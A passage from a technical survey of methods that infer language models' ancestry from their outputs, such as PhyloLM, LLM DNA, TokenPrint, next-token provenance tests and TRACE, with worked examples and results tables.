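Suppose A and B are children of one model, C and D are children of another, and the developers of B and D changed their models much more than the developers of A and C did. The branches leading to A and C have length 0.1, those leading to B and D have length 0.4, and the branch connecting the two pairs has length 0.1. Adding up the branches between each pair gives these distances:

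| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

A and C are the closest pair, although they have different parents. Neighbour joining corrects for this by subtracting a term that is larger for models that are far from everything:

*Q*(*i*, *j*) = *D*(*i*, *j*) − (*R*ᵢ + *R*ⱼ)/(*n* − 2)

Here *n* is the number of models and *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s distances to all the others. These sums are 1.4 for both A and C, and 2.0 for both B and D. *Q* is therefore 0.5 − 3.4/2 = −1.2 for the pair A–B, and 0.3 − 2.8/2 = −1.1 for the pair A–C. The algorithm joins the pair with the lowest *Q*. A–B and C–D tie at −1.2, and joining either pair gives the correct tree.

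With four models, neighbour joining reduces to comparing the three ways to split them into two pairs and picking the split with the smallest total distance within the pairs, as Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter prove in *Why neighbor-joining works*. In the example, the distances A–B and C–D add up to 1.0, while the total for each of the other two splits is 1.2.

Neighbour joining is certain to find the right tree if every measured distance differs from its true value by less than half the length of the shortest branch. In the example, the shortest branch is 0.1, so each error must be less than 0.05. PhyloLM's typical variation of 0.04 in *S* becomes about 0.05 in *D* when *S* is near 0.8, so the guarantee does not cover branches as short as 0.1. Mihaescu and colleagues show that the algorithm often succeeds well outside this limit, but different prompts could still move a short branch in a PhyloLM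 tree.

Taking few runs per prompt distorts the tree less than it distorts the scores. On average, it adds a fixed amount to all of a model's distances. This lengthens the branch that leads to that model but, as Mihaescu and colleagues show, doesn't change the shape of the tree.

### Known relationships

The clearest test of PhyloLM used nine documented models from the Mistral family. Mistral-7B is the ancestor of the other eight. Its three children in the test are OpenChat 3.5, the parent of TenyxChat and MedChat; OpenHermes 2.5, the parent of NeuralHermes and H4rmoniousAnthea; and Zephyr-7B-beta, the parent of DocsGPT. Yax and colleagues gave PhyloLM only the five youngest models, so that the ancestors were missing, as they usually are in biology.

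With the mathematics prompts, PhyloLM recovered the correct tree. Five models can form 15 different unrooted trees, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time. With the code prompts, the tree had the same shape but the wrong root. Neighbour joining produces an unrooted tree, and the root is added only to draw it, so the correct root in the mathematics tree is no evidence that PhyloLM can identify which model came first. Yax and colleagues drew their larger trees without a root.

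In the tree of open models and the closed models that accept plain prompts, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear groups. The similarity scores also revealed some individual relationships. For example, each of the three Dolly models, fine-tuned from Pythia models of three sizes, was unusually similar to the Pythia model of its own size. But Yax and colleagues judged the large trees mainly by looking for groups of related models, and did not calculate what share of known parent-child pairs ended up next to each other.

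Closed models often have no record to check the results against. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was closest to davinci-002, which the researchers suggest is its most likely parent, though they say they can't be sure. The versions of GPT-4 from November 2023 onwards resembled one another but were very different from earlier ones. OpenAI may have changed its training methods or started from a different base model, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

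### How chat interfaces change the prompt

Most closed models are available only through a chat interface, which adds hidden text to the prompt to mark where the user's message begins and ends. In the genetic analogy, the model then responds to a different gene. For example, one prompt is a fragment of a question-and-answer website that ends with the word "Close". Two Llama models continued it with "vote", as the website does, but GPT-4 began a reply to the user with "I'm".

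The effect was large enough that Mistral-7B, which Yax and colleagues ran directly, did not appear close to what they list as the same model used through Mistral's chat interface. When they put all the models into one tree, the chat models shared one branch, regardless of who had made them.

The researchers therefore drew separate trees for the two groups. Only 14 of the 45 closed models, all from OpenAI, accepted plain prompts and could join the open models' tree. In the chat tree, Google's PaLM and Gemini models shared a branch and Anthropic's Claude models had their own. These branches could partly reflect each company's hidden text, since models from the same company often share an interface. Putting the open models into a chat format might make the two groups comparable, but the researchers note that developers train on different formats, so any single format would favour some models.

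### Convergence through shared training data

OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW-1B come from three organizations, yet PhyloLM mixed them together in the mathematics tree. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the models' shared training on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some small GPT-3 models also appeared nearby, so the researchers suggested that OpenAI had trained them on Common Crawl too.

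This is convergence, not descent. Each organization trained its model from scratch, and the models' next-word probabilities became similar because the models learned to predict the same web pages. A dendrogram still joins them at a branching point, just as it would join models derived from a common parent.

Shared data can make unrelated models more alike than a parent and its child. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between models, in bits per byte of text, using the probabilities the models gave to 10,000 texts. The divergence is 0 for models with identical probabilities.

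| Models compared | Typical divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M models trained from different random seeds | About 0.1 |
| A base model and its fine-tune | 0.40 |
| A model and its 8-bit quantized copy | 0.44 |
| Random pairs of the same type, such as two Llama 2 models | 0.95 |
| Random pairs of different types | 2.2 |

The Pythia models in the first row have no common ancestor, but they were about four times closer to one another than a base model typically was to its own fine-tune. They are an extreme case, because they share an architecture and a training recipe as well as data, and they are much smaller than many of the models in the other rows. Still, any threshold on this measure that classified most of the fine-tunes as related to their base models would also classify the Pythia models as related to one another. By contrast, Zeng and colleagues found almost no similarity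 between the weights of models they trained on the same data from different seeds.

PhyloLM's own results include a similar case. With the code prompts, Falcon-7B appeared closer to Falcon-40B, which its developers trained separately, than to its child, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The researchers suspect that the child's fine-tuning included a lot of code.

Convergence also makes PhyloLM's successes harder to interpret. Yax and colleagues sort models into families largely by name, but developers usually train the different sizes in a product line separately. Their list of models gives no parent for LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B or any of the OPT and Pythia base models. So when PhyloLM groups the OPT models together, it is detecting a shared recipe, not descent. The Dolly models are better evidence that PhyloLM can detect descent, since each matched the particular Pythia model its developers started from.

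Some of these similarities depend on the subject of the prompts. On mathematics, OPT models resembled Pythia and GPT-3, but on code they differed from nearly everything except the smaller and older GPT-3 models. *LLM DNA*, a later paper that surveys models by their outputs, criticizes earlier methods for depending on specific tasks. Even agreement across subjects would not prove descent, because two developers may have used the same data for both subjects.

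Among closed models, even the kind of convergence is uncertain. Claude 3 models resembled Google's models much more on code than on mathematics. Yax and colleagues suggest that the companies trained their models on similar code or that one model's training data included text generated by another. The second would be a form of distillation, but the similarity score can't distinguish it from the first.

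### Predicting benchmark scores

Yax and colleagues also used PhyloLM to predict how well models would do on six standard benchmarks. They described each model by its similarity to the others, compressed these similarities into 15 numbers, and fitted a formula to predict benchmark scores from them. To test the formula, they left out one family of models at a time, fitted it to the rest, and predicted the omitted family's scores.

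Across the six benchmarks and two sets of prompts, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68, which corresponds to explaining about half the variance in scores between models. The results differed considerably by benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mathematics prompts | Code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| ARC | School science questions | 0.82 | 0.76 |
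| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A high correlation means that the formula ranked the models well, but its predicted scores could still be wrong. If every prediction were ten points too high, the correlation would be the same.

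The researchers also measured correlations within single families, to check that the formula's accuracy did not come only from some families being better than others. The average correlation within a family was 0.64, although some families had only five or six models. Within the Mistral family, however, the correlation on TruthfulQA was about 0.1 with either set of prompts.

These predictions are useful for estimating a new model's ability with little compute, but they are weak evidence that PhyloLM measures ancestry. Because the researchers left out whole families, the formula had to predict a model's score mainly from its resemblance to unrelated models. This works only if models of similar ability tend to choose similar words even when they have no common ancestor. Size could explain much of this, since larger models usually score higher and predict text better. Someone who reads PhyloLM's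 tree as a genealogy may therefore mistake similar ability for shared ancestry.

### Reading the branches

In a PhyloLM tree, the length of the path between two models approximates the distance between their answers. The public web tool, also called *PhyloLM*, describes its tree the same way and lets users add models from Hugging Face. Two models on neighbouring branches give similar answers to the chosen prompts, which may be due to shared descent or to convergence.

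Yax and colleagues' large tree includes parent models as well as their descendants. Neighbour joining places every model at the tip of a branch, so Mistral-7B appears at a tip, as its children do. If the distances were exact and fitted a tree perfectly, Mistral-7B's branch would have length zero, which would place it at the branching point. With real data, the limited number of runs lengthens each model's branch, so the parent does not stand out.

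Branch length does not measure time either. PhyloLM uses Nei's distance, which in genetics grows steadily with the time since two populations separated if genes change at a constant rate. Language models don't change at a constant rate. An afternoon of intensive fine-tuning can change a model's answers more than months of small revisions. Even the same kind of modification can produce branches of different lengths. Yax and colleagues found that quantized copies of Alibaba's small Qwen1.5 chat models were further from their originals than quantized copies of the large ones.

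The tree also depends on which models are included. The researchers found that a tree of very different models showed the relationships within each family only vaguely, whereas a tree of a few close relatives could separate them precisely. Neighbour joining returns a tree for any set of distances, even those among merged models, whose real history is a network. Neighbouring positions in a tree also have no false-positive rate, so checking whether one particular model derives from another requires a test of direct derivation, which compares the pair with unrelated models.

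## Surveys of hundreds of models by their outputs

Yax and colleagues judged PhyloLM's large trees mainly by eye. Three surveys from 2026 measured how often comparing outputs groups related models together. *LLM DNA* compares the full responses of 305 open models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compares the one-word answers of 165 models. TokenPrint, by Wu and colleagues, covers only 32 models but checks its scores against relationships that developers have documented. All three methods find close relatives fairly well, but there is little evidence that they can show how whole families are related.

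### A model's behaviour as 128 numbers

LLM DNA, which its developers presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reduces each model to a list of 128 numbers in four steps:

1. Give the model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public benchmarks, and save its responses.
2. Turn each response into a list of numbers with a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. "Holiday" and "vacation" get similar lists although they are spelled differently.
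3. Join the 600 lists end to end. With the default embedding model, this gives about 2.5 million numbers.
4. Multiply the result by a fixed matrix of random numbers that shrinks it to 128.

The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their lists. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that shortening the lists with a random matrix barely changes the distances among a limited number of them. With 128 numbers per list, the typical error in a distance is about 6%. The method uses the same matrix for every model, so users can add a new model without recomputing the others.

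### What the two theorems prove

*LLM DNA* defines a model's "DNA" as any short list of numbers that preserves differences in behaviour. If *d* is the difference in behaviour between two models over all possible inputs, the distance between their lists must lie between *c*₁*d* and *c*₂*d*, for fixed positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂. For example, if *c*₁ is 0.9 and *c*₂ is 1.1, two models whose behaviour differs by 2 must have lists between 1.8 and 2.2 apart.

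The "inheritance" theorem states that a child's list will be within ε of its parent's if their behaviours differ by less than ε/*c*₂. The proof is one line of algebra and doesn't use the fact that one model came from the other. The paper defines "evolution" as any change that alters behaviour by less than some threshold. An unrelated model with similar behaviour would therefore meet the theorem's condition, while a child that fine-tuning had changed drastically might not.

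The "genetic determinism" theorem is the converse: if two lists are less than *c*₁ε apart, the models' behaviours differ by less than ε. Similar lists unsurprisingly imply similar behaviour, because each list summarises a model's behaviour, whereas genes help cause an organism's traits.

Both theorems are correct, but they follow directly from the definition and provide no evidence about how real models inherit traits. The theory also compares the scores that models give to every possible output, whereas the method compares embeddings of sampled responses to 600 prompts. Only experiments can show whether those embeddings reveal ancestry.

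### Accuracy on documented pairs

To answer this question, the researchers took 83 related pairs from Hugging Face's records and added 83 random pairs, which they treated as unrelated. They trained a standard classifier on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They also ran a harder test on only models with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The ranges for LLM DNA cover three embedding models.

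| Method | Accuracy, all models | AUC, all models | Accuracy, same tokenizer | AUC, same tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call models from the same organization related | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| PhyloLM distances | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LLM DNA | 0.92–0.93 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.93–0.96 |

The first row shows that LLM DNA does more than recognize an organization's style. Only about a third of the related pairs matched two models from the same organization, so a method that recognized only that style would have missed most of them.

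The test set had only about 33 pairs, so one error changes the accuracy by three percentage points. Random pairs are also easy to reject, because most come from different families. In the same-tokenizer test, about 68% of the pairs were related, judging by how often random guesses of "related" were right. Always answering "related" would therefore have scored about 0.68, so 0.83 to 0.87 is a more modest result than it looks.

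The content of the prompts hardly affects accuracy, which was 0.95 when the researchers replaced the benchmark questions with strings of 100 random words. This suggests that the method detects general patterns in how models respond more than knowledge of any subject.

### The undocumented relationships

*LLM DNA* also proposes relationships that Hugging Face's records lack. The best supported involve Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Microsoft's Orca-2-13B. According to the paper, both model cards describe the model as a fine-tune of Llama but do not give the version. The cards are independent evidence of descent from Llama, but the version is less certain because the researchers inferred it from each model's position on a two-dimensional map. Vicuna fell among the Llama base models, and Orca 2 fell among the Llama chat models.

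The other proposed relationships came from pairs that were first counted as errors because the classifier labeled them as related but the records listed no relationship. The researchers examined these pairs and listed 15 as examples of undocumented relationships.

| Type of pair | Number | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Two of Alibaba's own Qwen models | 9 | Same developer, but every pair has two different sizes, so neither model is an ordinary fine-tune of the other |
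| A derivative and a model from another family (Llama 3 or gpt-oss-20b) | 2 | None given; the derivative's name indicates that it comes from Qwen3-0.6B |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1 | None given |
| Other pairs that include a third party's model | 3 | None given for the individual pairs |

The paper argues that many of these pairs are either publicly documented as related or probably related because they belong to the same family. That is reasonable for the Qwen models if "related" includes sharing a developer and recipe, but it does not establish descent. The three pairs that cross families look like ordinary false positives. If researchers count a classifier's errors as discoveries without separate evidence, no result could show that the classifier is wrong.

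### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner collected much less text from each model. He used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, to ask for things like a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Ten such tasks in four languages made 40 questions. Most models answered each question 30 times, and expensive ones 15 times. The survey collected 326,047 responses and cost $34.44.

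Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. GPT-4o divided its answers mainly among 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner compares two models' answers to a question by Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of answer frequencies and *M* is their average, the divergence is

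½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. (Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Bruckner does not use.) Suppose one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 half the time. *M* is then 75% for 42 and 25% for 37, and the divergence is about 0.31. The score for a pair of models is the average over the questions.

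When Bruckner split a model's answers into two halves and compared them, the median score was 0.140, compared with 0.463 for different models. This makes the method good at checking whether a service is providing the model it advertises. When the threshold is set so that false alarms and missed substitutions have the same rate, that rate is 7.3%. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents another fingerprinting method, notes that the original tests of LLM DNA and PhyloLM did not establish whether they can identify an exact model when its sampling settings change.

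### Good neighbours and bad clusters

To test whether the answers also reveal lineage, Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was right for 59.5% of the 163 models that had at least one relative in the survey, compared with 18.4% by chance. The method correctly placed 90% of the GPT models and 81% of the Mistral models, but only 58% of the Llama models.

Bruckner then built a dendrogram of all 165 models and cut it into 19 clusters, the same as the number of family labels. The clusters hardly matched the families, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.023. This index measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of models belong together, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones.

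Both results can hold because a nearest-neighbour test requires only that each model's closest neighbour be a relative, whereas a clustering test requires whole families to group together. Suppose families A and B have four models each, and each family consists of two close pairs, with the models in a pair 0.1 apart. One pair from A is 0.3 from one pair from B, and the remaining two pairs are also 0.3 from each other. All other distances are 0.5. Every model's nearest neighbour is in its own family, so the nearest-neighbour test gives 100%. But cutting the dendrogram into two clusters puts half of each family in each cluster, and the adjusted Rand index is −0.17, slightly worse than chance.

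Real families can split this way when a developer changes its training methods between generations, or when its models differ greatly in size. Bruckner gives two reasons for the weak clustering. The labels include 17 unrelated models grouped as "other" and several families with only one member, and lineage shows up in a model's nearest neighbours rather than in compact clusters.

The second part is more convincing. The measured distances themselves do not follow family lines at large scales. The labels alone could not have brought the index so close to zero, because the "other" group supplies only about a tenth of the pairs that share a label, and only two models had no relative in the survey. A poorly fitting dendrogram is not the main problem either, because distances in the dendrogram correlated at 0.886 with the measured ones.

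Outside evidence supports some of the results. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, and Bruckner concludes that heavy further training can erase the signal. Writer's Palmyra X5, which the company markets as its own model, scored 0.141 against an open Qwen3 model, about the same as two halves of one model's answers score against each other. Bruckner reports this as a statistical finding, not an accusation, and no independent evidence confirms that the two models are related.

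### Scores for documented relationships

Wu and colleagues designed TokenPrint around pairs of models whose relationship is documented, so that users can compare a new score with the scores of known pairs. They give each model 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of France is", and run one forward pass on each, a single calculation through the network that generates no text. PhyloLM needs 4,096 short queries.

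For each prompt, TokenPrint records the 20 tokens that a model ranks highest near its last layer. To compare two models, it divides the number of tokens their lists share by the number that appear on at least one list. Two lists that share ten tokens therefore score 10/30, or 0.33. Some overlap occurs because certain tokens are common everywhere, so TokenPrint also compares the models' lists for different prompts and subtracts that score.

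| Documented relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Base model and its fine-tune | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of model within one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None on record | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The averages roughly track relatedness, but the first row shows again that shared data can look like descent. The second row is based on only three pairs. Scores in different rows overlap, so Wu and colleagues offer them as reference ranges, not as thresholds for judging a single pair.

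The researchers also compared TokenPrint with a baseline modelled on PhyloLM. On 26 models, TokenPrint distinguished pairs within a family from pairs across families with an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.765 for the baseline. The baseline used TokenPrint's factual prompts and a different overlap formula from PhyloLM's, so its score is not a result for PhyloLM itself. Most competent models put "Paris" first for the capital of France, so a measure based on probabilities shows little difference between them. The tokens ranked second to twentieth vary more, which probably explains much of TokenPrint's advantage on these prompts.

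A harder test used five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on outputs of its larger R1 model. TokenPrint ranked 33 candidates for each. The true base came first once and second four times, each time behind a close relative such as the chat version of the same base. When the researchers removed the true base from the candidates, another model from the same developer came first every time, so the top result can look plausible even when the true base is missing.

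### Do Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama?

*LLM DNA* builds a tree of its models by neighbour joining. The branches for Qwen and Google's Gemma are longer than those for Llama, and the paper concludes that "Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than the Llama series". The paper's conference slides repeat that the tree reveals different evolutionary rates.

As in PhyloLM's tree, branch length measures change in behaviour, not time. This tree uses no release dates, so it can't show how fast a family changes. For example, a family that changes by 4 units in two years has a longer branch than one that changes by 3 units in one year, even though it changes more slowly.

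Branch length is also a poor measure of how much developers have changed a model. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 chat model on sets of mathematics problems of different sizes. Ten examples moved it by 0.69 and 10,000 examples moved it by 0.80, so a thousand times more data added only 16%. Part of the 0.69 may be noise, because the method samples responses at random and two runs of the unchanged model would differ. For Qwen3 models, the responses also include any reasoning the model writes before its answer, so adopting that format could lengthen a branch considerably in a single release.

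*LLM DNA* may also misplace the root of its tree, because it uses midpoint rooting. As *Assessing the accuracy of phylogenetic rooting methods on prokaryotic gene families* explains, this method places the root halfway along the longest path in the tree. That is correct if the models at the two ends have changed equally since their common ancestor. If one has changed by 6 units and the other by 2, the path is 8 units long, and midpoint rooting places the ancestor 4 units from each, as if they had changed equally.

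Biologists call the assumption of even rates a molecular clock, and *Rooting phylogenetic trees under the coalescent model using site pattern probabilities* lists midpoint rooting among the methods that are sensitive to it. Mai, Sayyari and Mirarab (2017), in *Minimum variance rooting of phylogenetic trees and implications for species tree reconstruction*, propose a more accurate alternative, but they justify it for random departures from the clock, which excludes a family that consistently changes faster. If Qwen and Gemma do evolve faster, the root of the tree may well be in the wrong place, and the order of events that the paper reads from root to tip may well be wrong too.

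A study with release dates gives little support to the claim that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster, though it doesn't disprove it. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared the responses of 32 models from six families to 10,000 prompts. For models released from 2024 to 2026, the distances between consecutive releases were broadly comparable across families, including Qwen and Llama. The study doesn't fully test the claim, because it included no Gemma models and measured change per release, not per year. One of its five Qwen models was also an outlier, so any estimate of Qwen's speed would depend heavily on whether that model is included.

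### Close relatives and deep branches

The evidence for close relatives is fairly consistent, even though the surveys used very different outputs. The nearest neighbour belonged to the same family for 59.5% of Bruckner's models and for 21 of the 32 that Qiao and colleagues studied. TokenPrint usually found the right small group of candidates, and LLM DNA separated most documented pairs from random ones. An investigator could use any of these methods to shortlist possible relatives, but not to identify the parent.

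Deep branches, which join whole families, have much weaker support. Bruckner's clusters barely matched the families, and Qiao and colleagues' dendrogram also mixed recent models from different companies. LLM DNA's high accuracy is not evidence for the deep branches of its tree, because the paper tested pairs of models and not the order in which families join. TokenPrint did not test a tree.

More data might not solve this problem, because base models that different companies trained from scratch have no common ancestor. Qiao and colleagues also found that models from different families have become more alike over time, and a tree whose branches only divide cannot show this convergence.

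Distances between models can fit a tree well even when the tree is not a genealogy. Any four models can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a total when the distances within its two pairs are added. If the distances fit a tree exactly, the two largest totals are equal. Qiao and colleagues found that these two totals differed on average by only about 3% of the largest distance between any two models, although their dendrogram only partially reflected lineage.

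## Finding parent and child from a model's answers

To identify a model's parent from a shortlist of relatives, an investigator has to test a specific pair of models and then find evidence of which came first.

### Agreement on the next token

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another using only the next token each produces. Their prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The similarity between two models is the share of prompts on which both give the same next token.

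To judge whether a score is high, the researchers also measure how often the suspected child agrees with control models, which should be unrelated to it but do similar work. If the suspected parent writes code, for example, some of the controls should too. The test is positive only if the suspected child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. The difference is 0.06, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.57 × 0.43/1,000), or about 0.022. That is about 2.7 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. Ten controls give ten p-values. Under the Holm–Bonferroni method, the smallest must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

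This procedure limits errors from an unlucky choice of prompts, but not how often the test flags unrelated models, because its null hypothesis is that the candidate is no more similar to the suspect than a control is. Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the two models are independent. An unrelated candidate that learned from much the same data as the suspect may really be more similar to it than any control, and extra prompts then make the test more likely to flag it. If the candidate's true rate of agreement with the suspect is 56% and the control's is 54%, the p-value is typically about 0.18 with 1,000 prompts and 0.002 with 10,000.

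Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections from Hugging Face. Bench-A has 10 pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 fine-tunes of them. Bench-B has 57 smaller pretrained models and 383 derivatives. For each model, the test either picked a parent from all the pretrained models or reported none. Precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the test found.

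| Prompts per model | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall was 80–90%. Using more prompts revealed more true parents but also more coincidental similarities, which lowered precision. Recall could not rise much further because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% of cases on Bench-A and 89% on Bench-B.

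Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it dropped to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, which includes specialized medical and coding models. Bench-B's answer key is also less reliable, because the researchers inferred some parents from models' names or similar weights.

### Chat templates and shared data

Other researchers' results with this test vary widely. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran it on 160 true pairs and 2,400 false ones and obtained 99.3% precision and 91.3% recall. But Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found an AUC of only 0.556 on 770 pairs, barely better than guessing. They had given base models plain text but chat models their usual chat templates, which add hidden text around the prompt. When they gave every model plain text, the AUC rose to 0.988. Chat templates can therefore ruin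 the comparison, as they did for PhyloLM.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin's own method, also called Stemma but unrelated to the prototype for tracing merges, is less sensitive to the template. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars trace copies through the variants they share. The method uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. Under the mixed conditions, they obtained an AUC of 0.967 and detected 88% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

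Shared training data is a harder problem because it can make unrelated models look related. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the next-token test to Pythia-1.4B and a twin that its developers trained separately on the same text with duplicates removed. The twins agreed on 79.8% of prompts, whereas Pythia-1.4B agreed with one of its fine-tunes on only 77.1%. No control exceeded 64.5%. The test therefore gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for two models with no common ancestor.

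### Why agreement has no direction

Agreement between two models, like distance, is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. The test would usually still be positive if the two models swapped roles, because a base model also agrees with its fine-tune more than with unrelated models. Two siblings would often pass as well. Nikolić and colleagues could call the matching model a parent because they had limited the candidates to pretrained models.

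*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that similarity falls with each further round of fine-tuning. But a model can be equally similar to its grandparent and its grandchild, so measuring similarity across several generations does not show which model is the ancestor.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* extends next-token agreement to targets with several ancestors. Its algorithm tests whether the candidate closest to the target is unusually close, adds it to a set of likely ancestors if it is, and repeats this until no remaining candidate passes. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both of them 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. But the set does not show which ancestor is the parent, and it would probably also include a child of the target if one were among the candidates.

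If the weights are available, a third model, W, can help identify which of two models is the parent. Suppose B and W are both children of A, and fine-tuning moved them equally far from A in directions at right angles. Measured from A, the directions to B and W have a cosine of 0. Measured from B, the directions to A and W have a cosine of about 0.71, because the direction to W leads partly back towards A. Li and colleagues therefore choose the model with the lower cosine as the parent, and were right for 95.3% of the pairs they tested. Each pair was a base model and one of its derivatives, and W was another model from the same family. The choice of W matters because, if W were a child of B, the same geometry would make B look like the parent of A.

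### A mark that children inherit

TRACE, a method by Ogawa and colleagues, uses a measure that changes sign when the two models swap places. Fine-tuning on a set of questions and answers raises the probability that the model assigns to those answers. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it should keep much of this rise, and its own fine-tuning should add a rise on a new task. TRACE gives a model a question and a known answer, and records the probability of each token in the answer. It works without the weights but needs token probabilities, which some paid interfaces don't provide.

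Let *S*ₘ(*x*, *y*) be the average logarithm of the probability that model *m* assigns to each token of answer *y* to question *x*. For a task τ, the deviation of *m* from another model *f* is

δ_τ(*f* → *m*) = average of [*S*ₘ(*x*, *y*) − *S*_f(*x*, *y*)] over the examples of τ

If *f* gives every token of the answers a probability of 0.5 and *m* gives every token 0.7, the deviation is log 0.7 − log 0.5, or about 0.34. In the other direction it is −0.34.

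When *f* is the parent of *m*, only the task used to make *m* should have a large deviation. The score for *f* as the parent of *m* is therefore

*s*(*f* → *m*) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|)

Here δ₍₁₎ is the largest deviation across the tasks, δ₍₂₎ is the second largest, and δ_min is the lowest, which is usually negative if *f* learned a task that *m* did not.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make P, then fine-tunes P on translation to make M, and M on summarizing to make C. The developer also makes a sibling of M by fine-tuning P on turning data into sentences. Suppose each step raises the fit to its own task and changes nothing else. The increases are 0.5 for mathematics, 0.6 for translation, 0.4 for summarizing and 0.3 for turning data into sentences.

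| Candidate parent of M | Mathematics | Translation | Summarizing | Data to sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (parent) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Base (grandparent) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C (child) | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sibling | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

P, the true parent, scores highest. The grandparent loses points because M has learned two tasks that the grandparent had not, and the sibling because it learned a task that M never did. Real fine-tuning also makes models forget. If training on translation lowered M's fit to mathematics by 0.2, the score for P would drop to 0.4.

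Ogawa and colleagues propose two ways to build a tree. TRACE-Edge computes the score for every ordered pair of models and finds the directed tree with the highest total, using the same algorithm as MoTHer. TRACE-Set lists the tasks on which each model beats the base by more than some threshold, then searches for a parent whose list is the same except for one missing task. M's list would be mathematics and translation, and P's would be mathematics alone. The researchers chose the threshold for each type of tree by picking the value that worked best on their other trees, so a user would need some trees whose structure is already known.

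### Results on 25 trees

The researchers tested both methods on the same 25 trees in which weight distances had found every link. The base models are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and the trees follow five designs, with five random seeds for each. Most trees contain a base, two children and four grandchildren, and one design adds a further generation of two models. The seven tasks are mathematics problems, translation, turning data into sentences, and four sets of texts to summarize.

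For each task, the researchers used 100 probes, which were either fine-tuning examples or held-out examples of the same kind. For comparison, they built an undirected tree from next-token agreement and pointed its links away from the known base. The table gives the share of models, excluding the base, for which each method found the correct parent.

| Method | Training examples as probes | Held-out examples as probes |
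|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| Tree from next-token agreement | 0.620 | 0.507 |
| Every model a child of the base | 0.317 | 0.317 |

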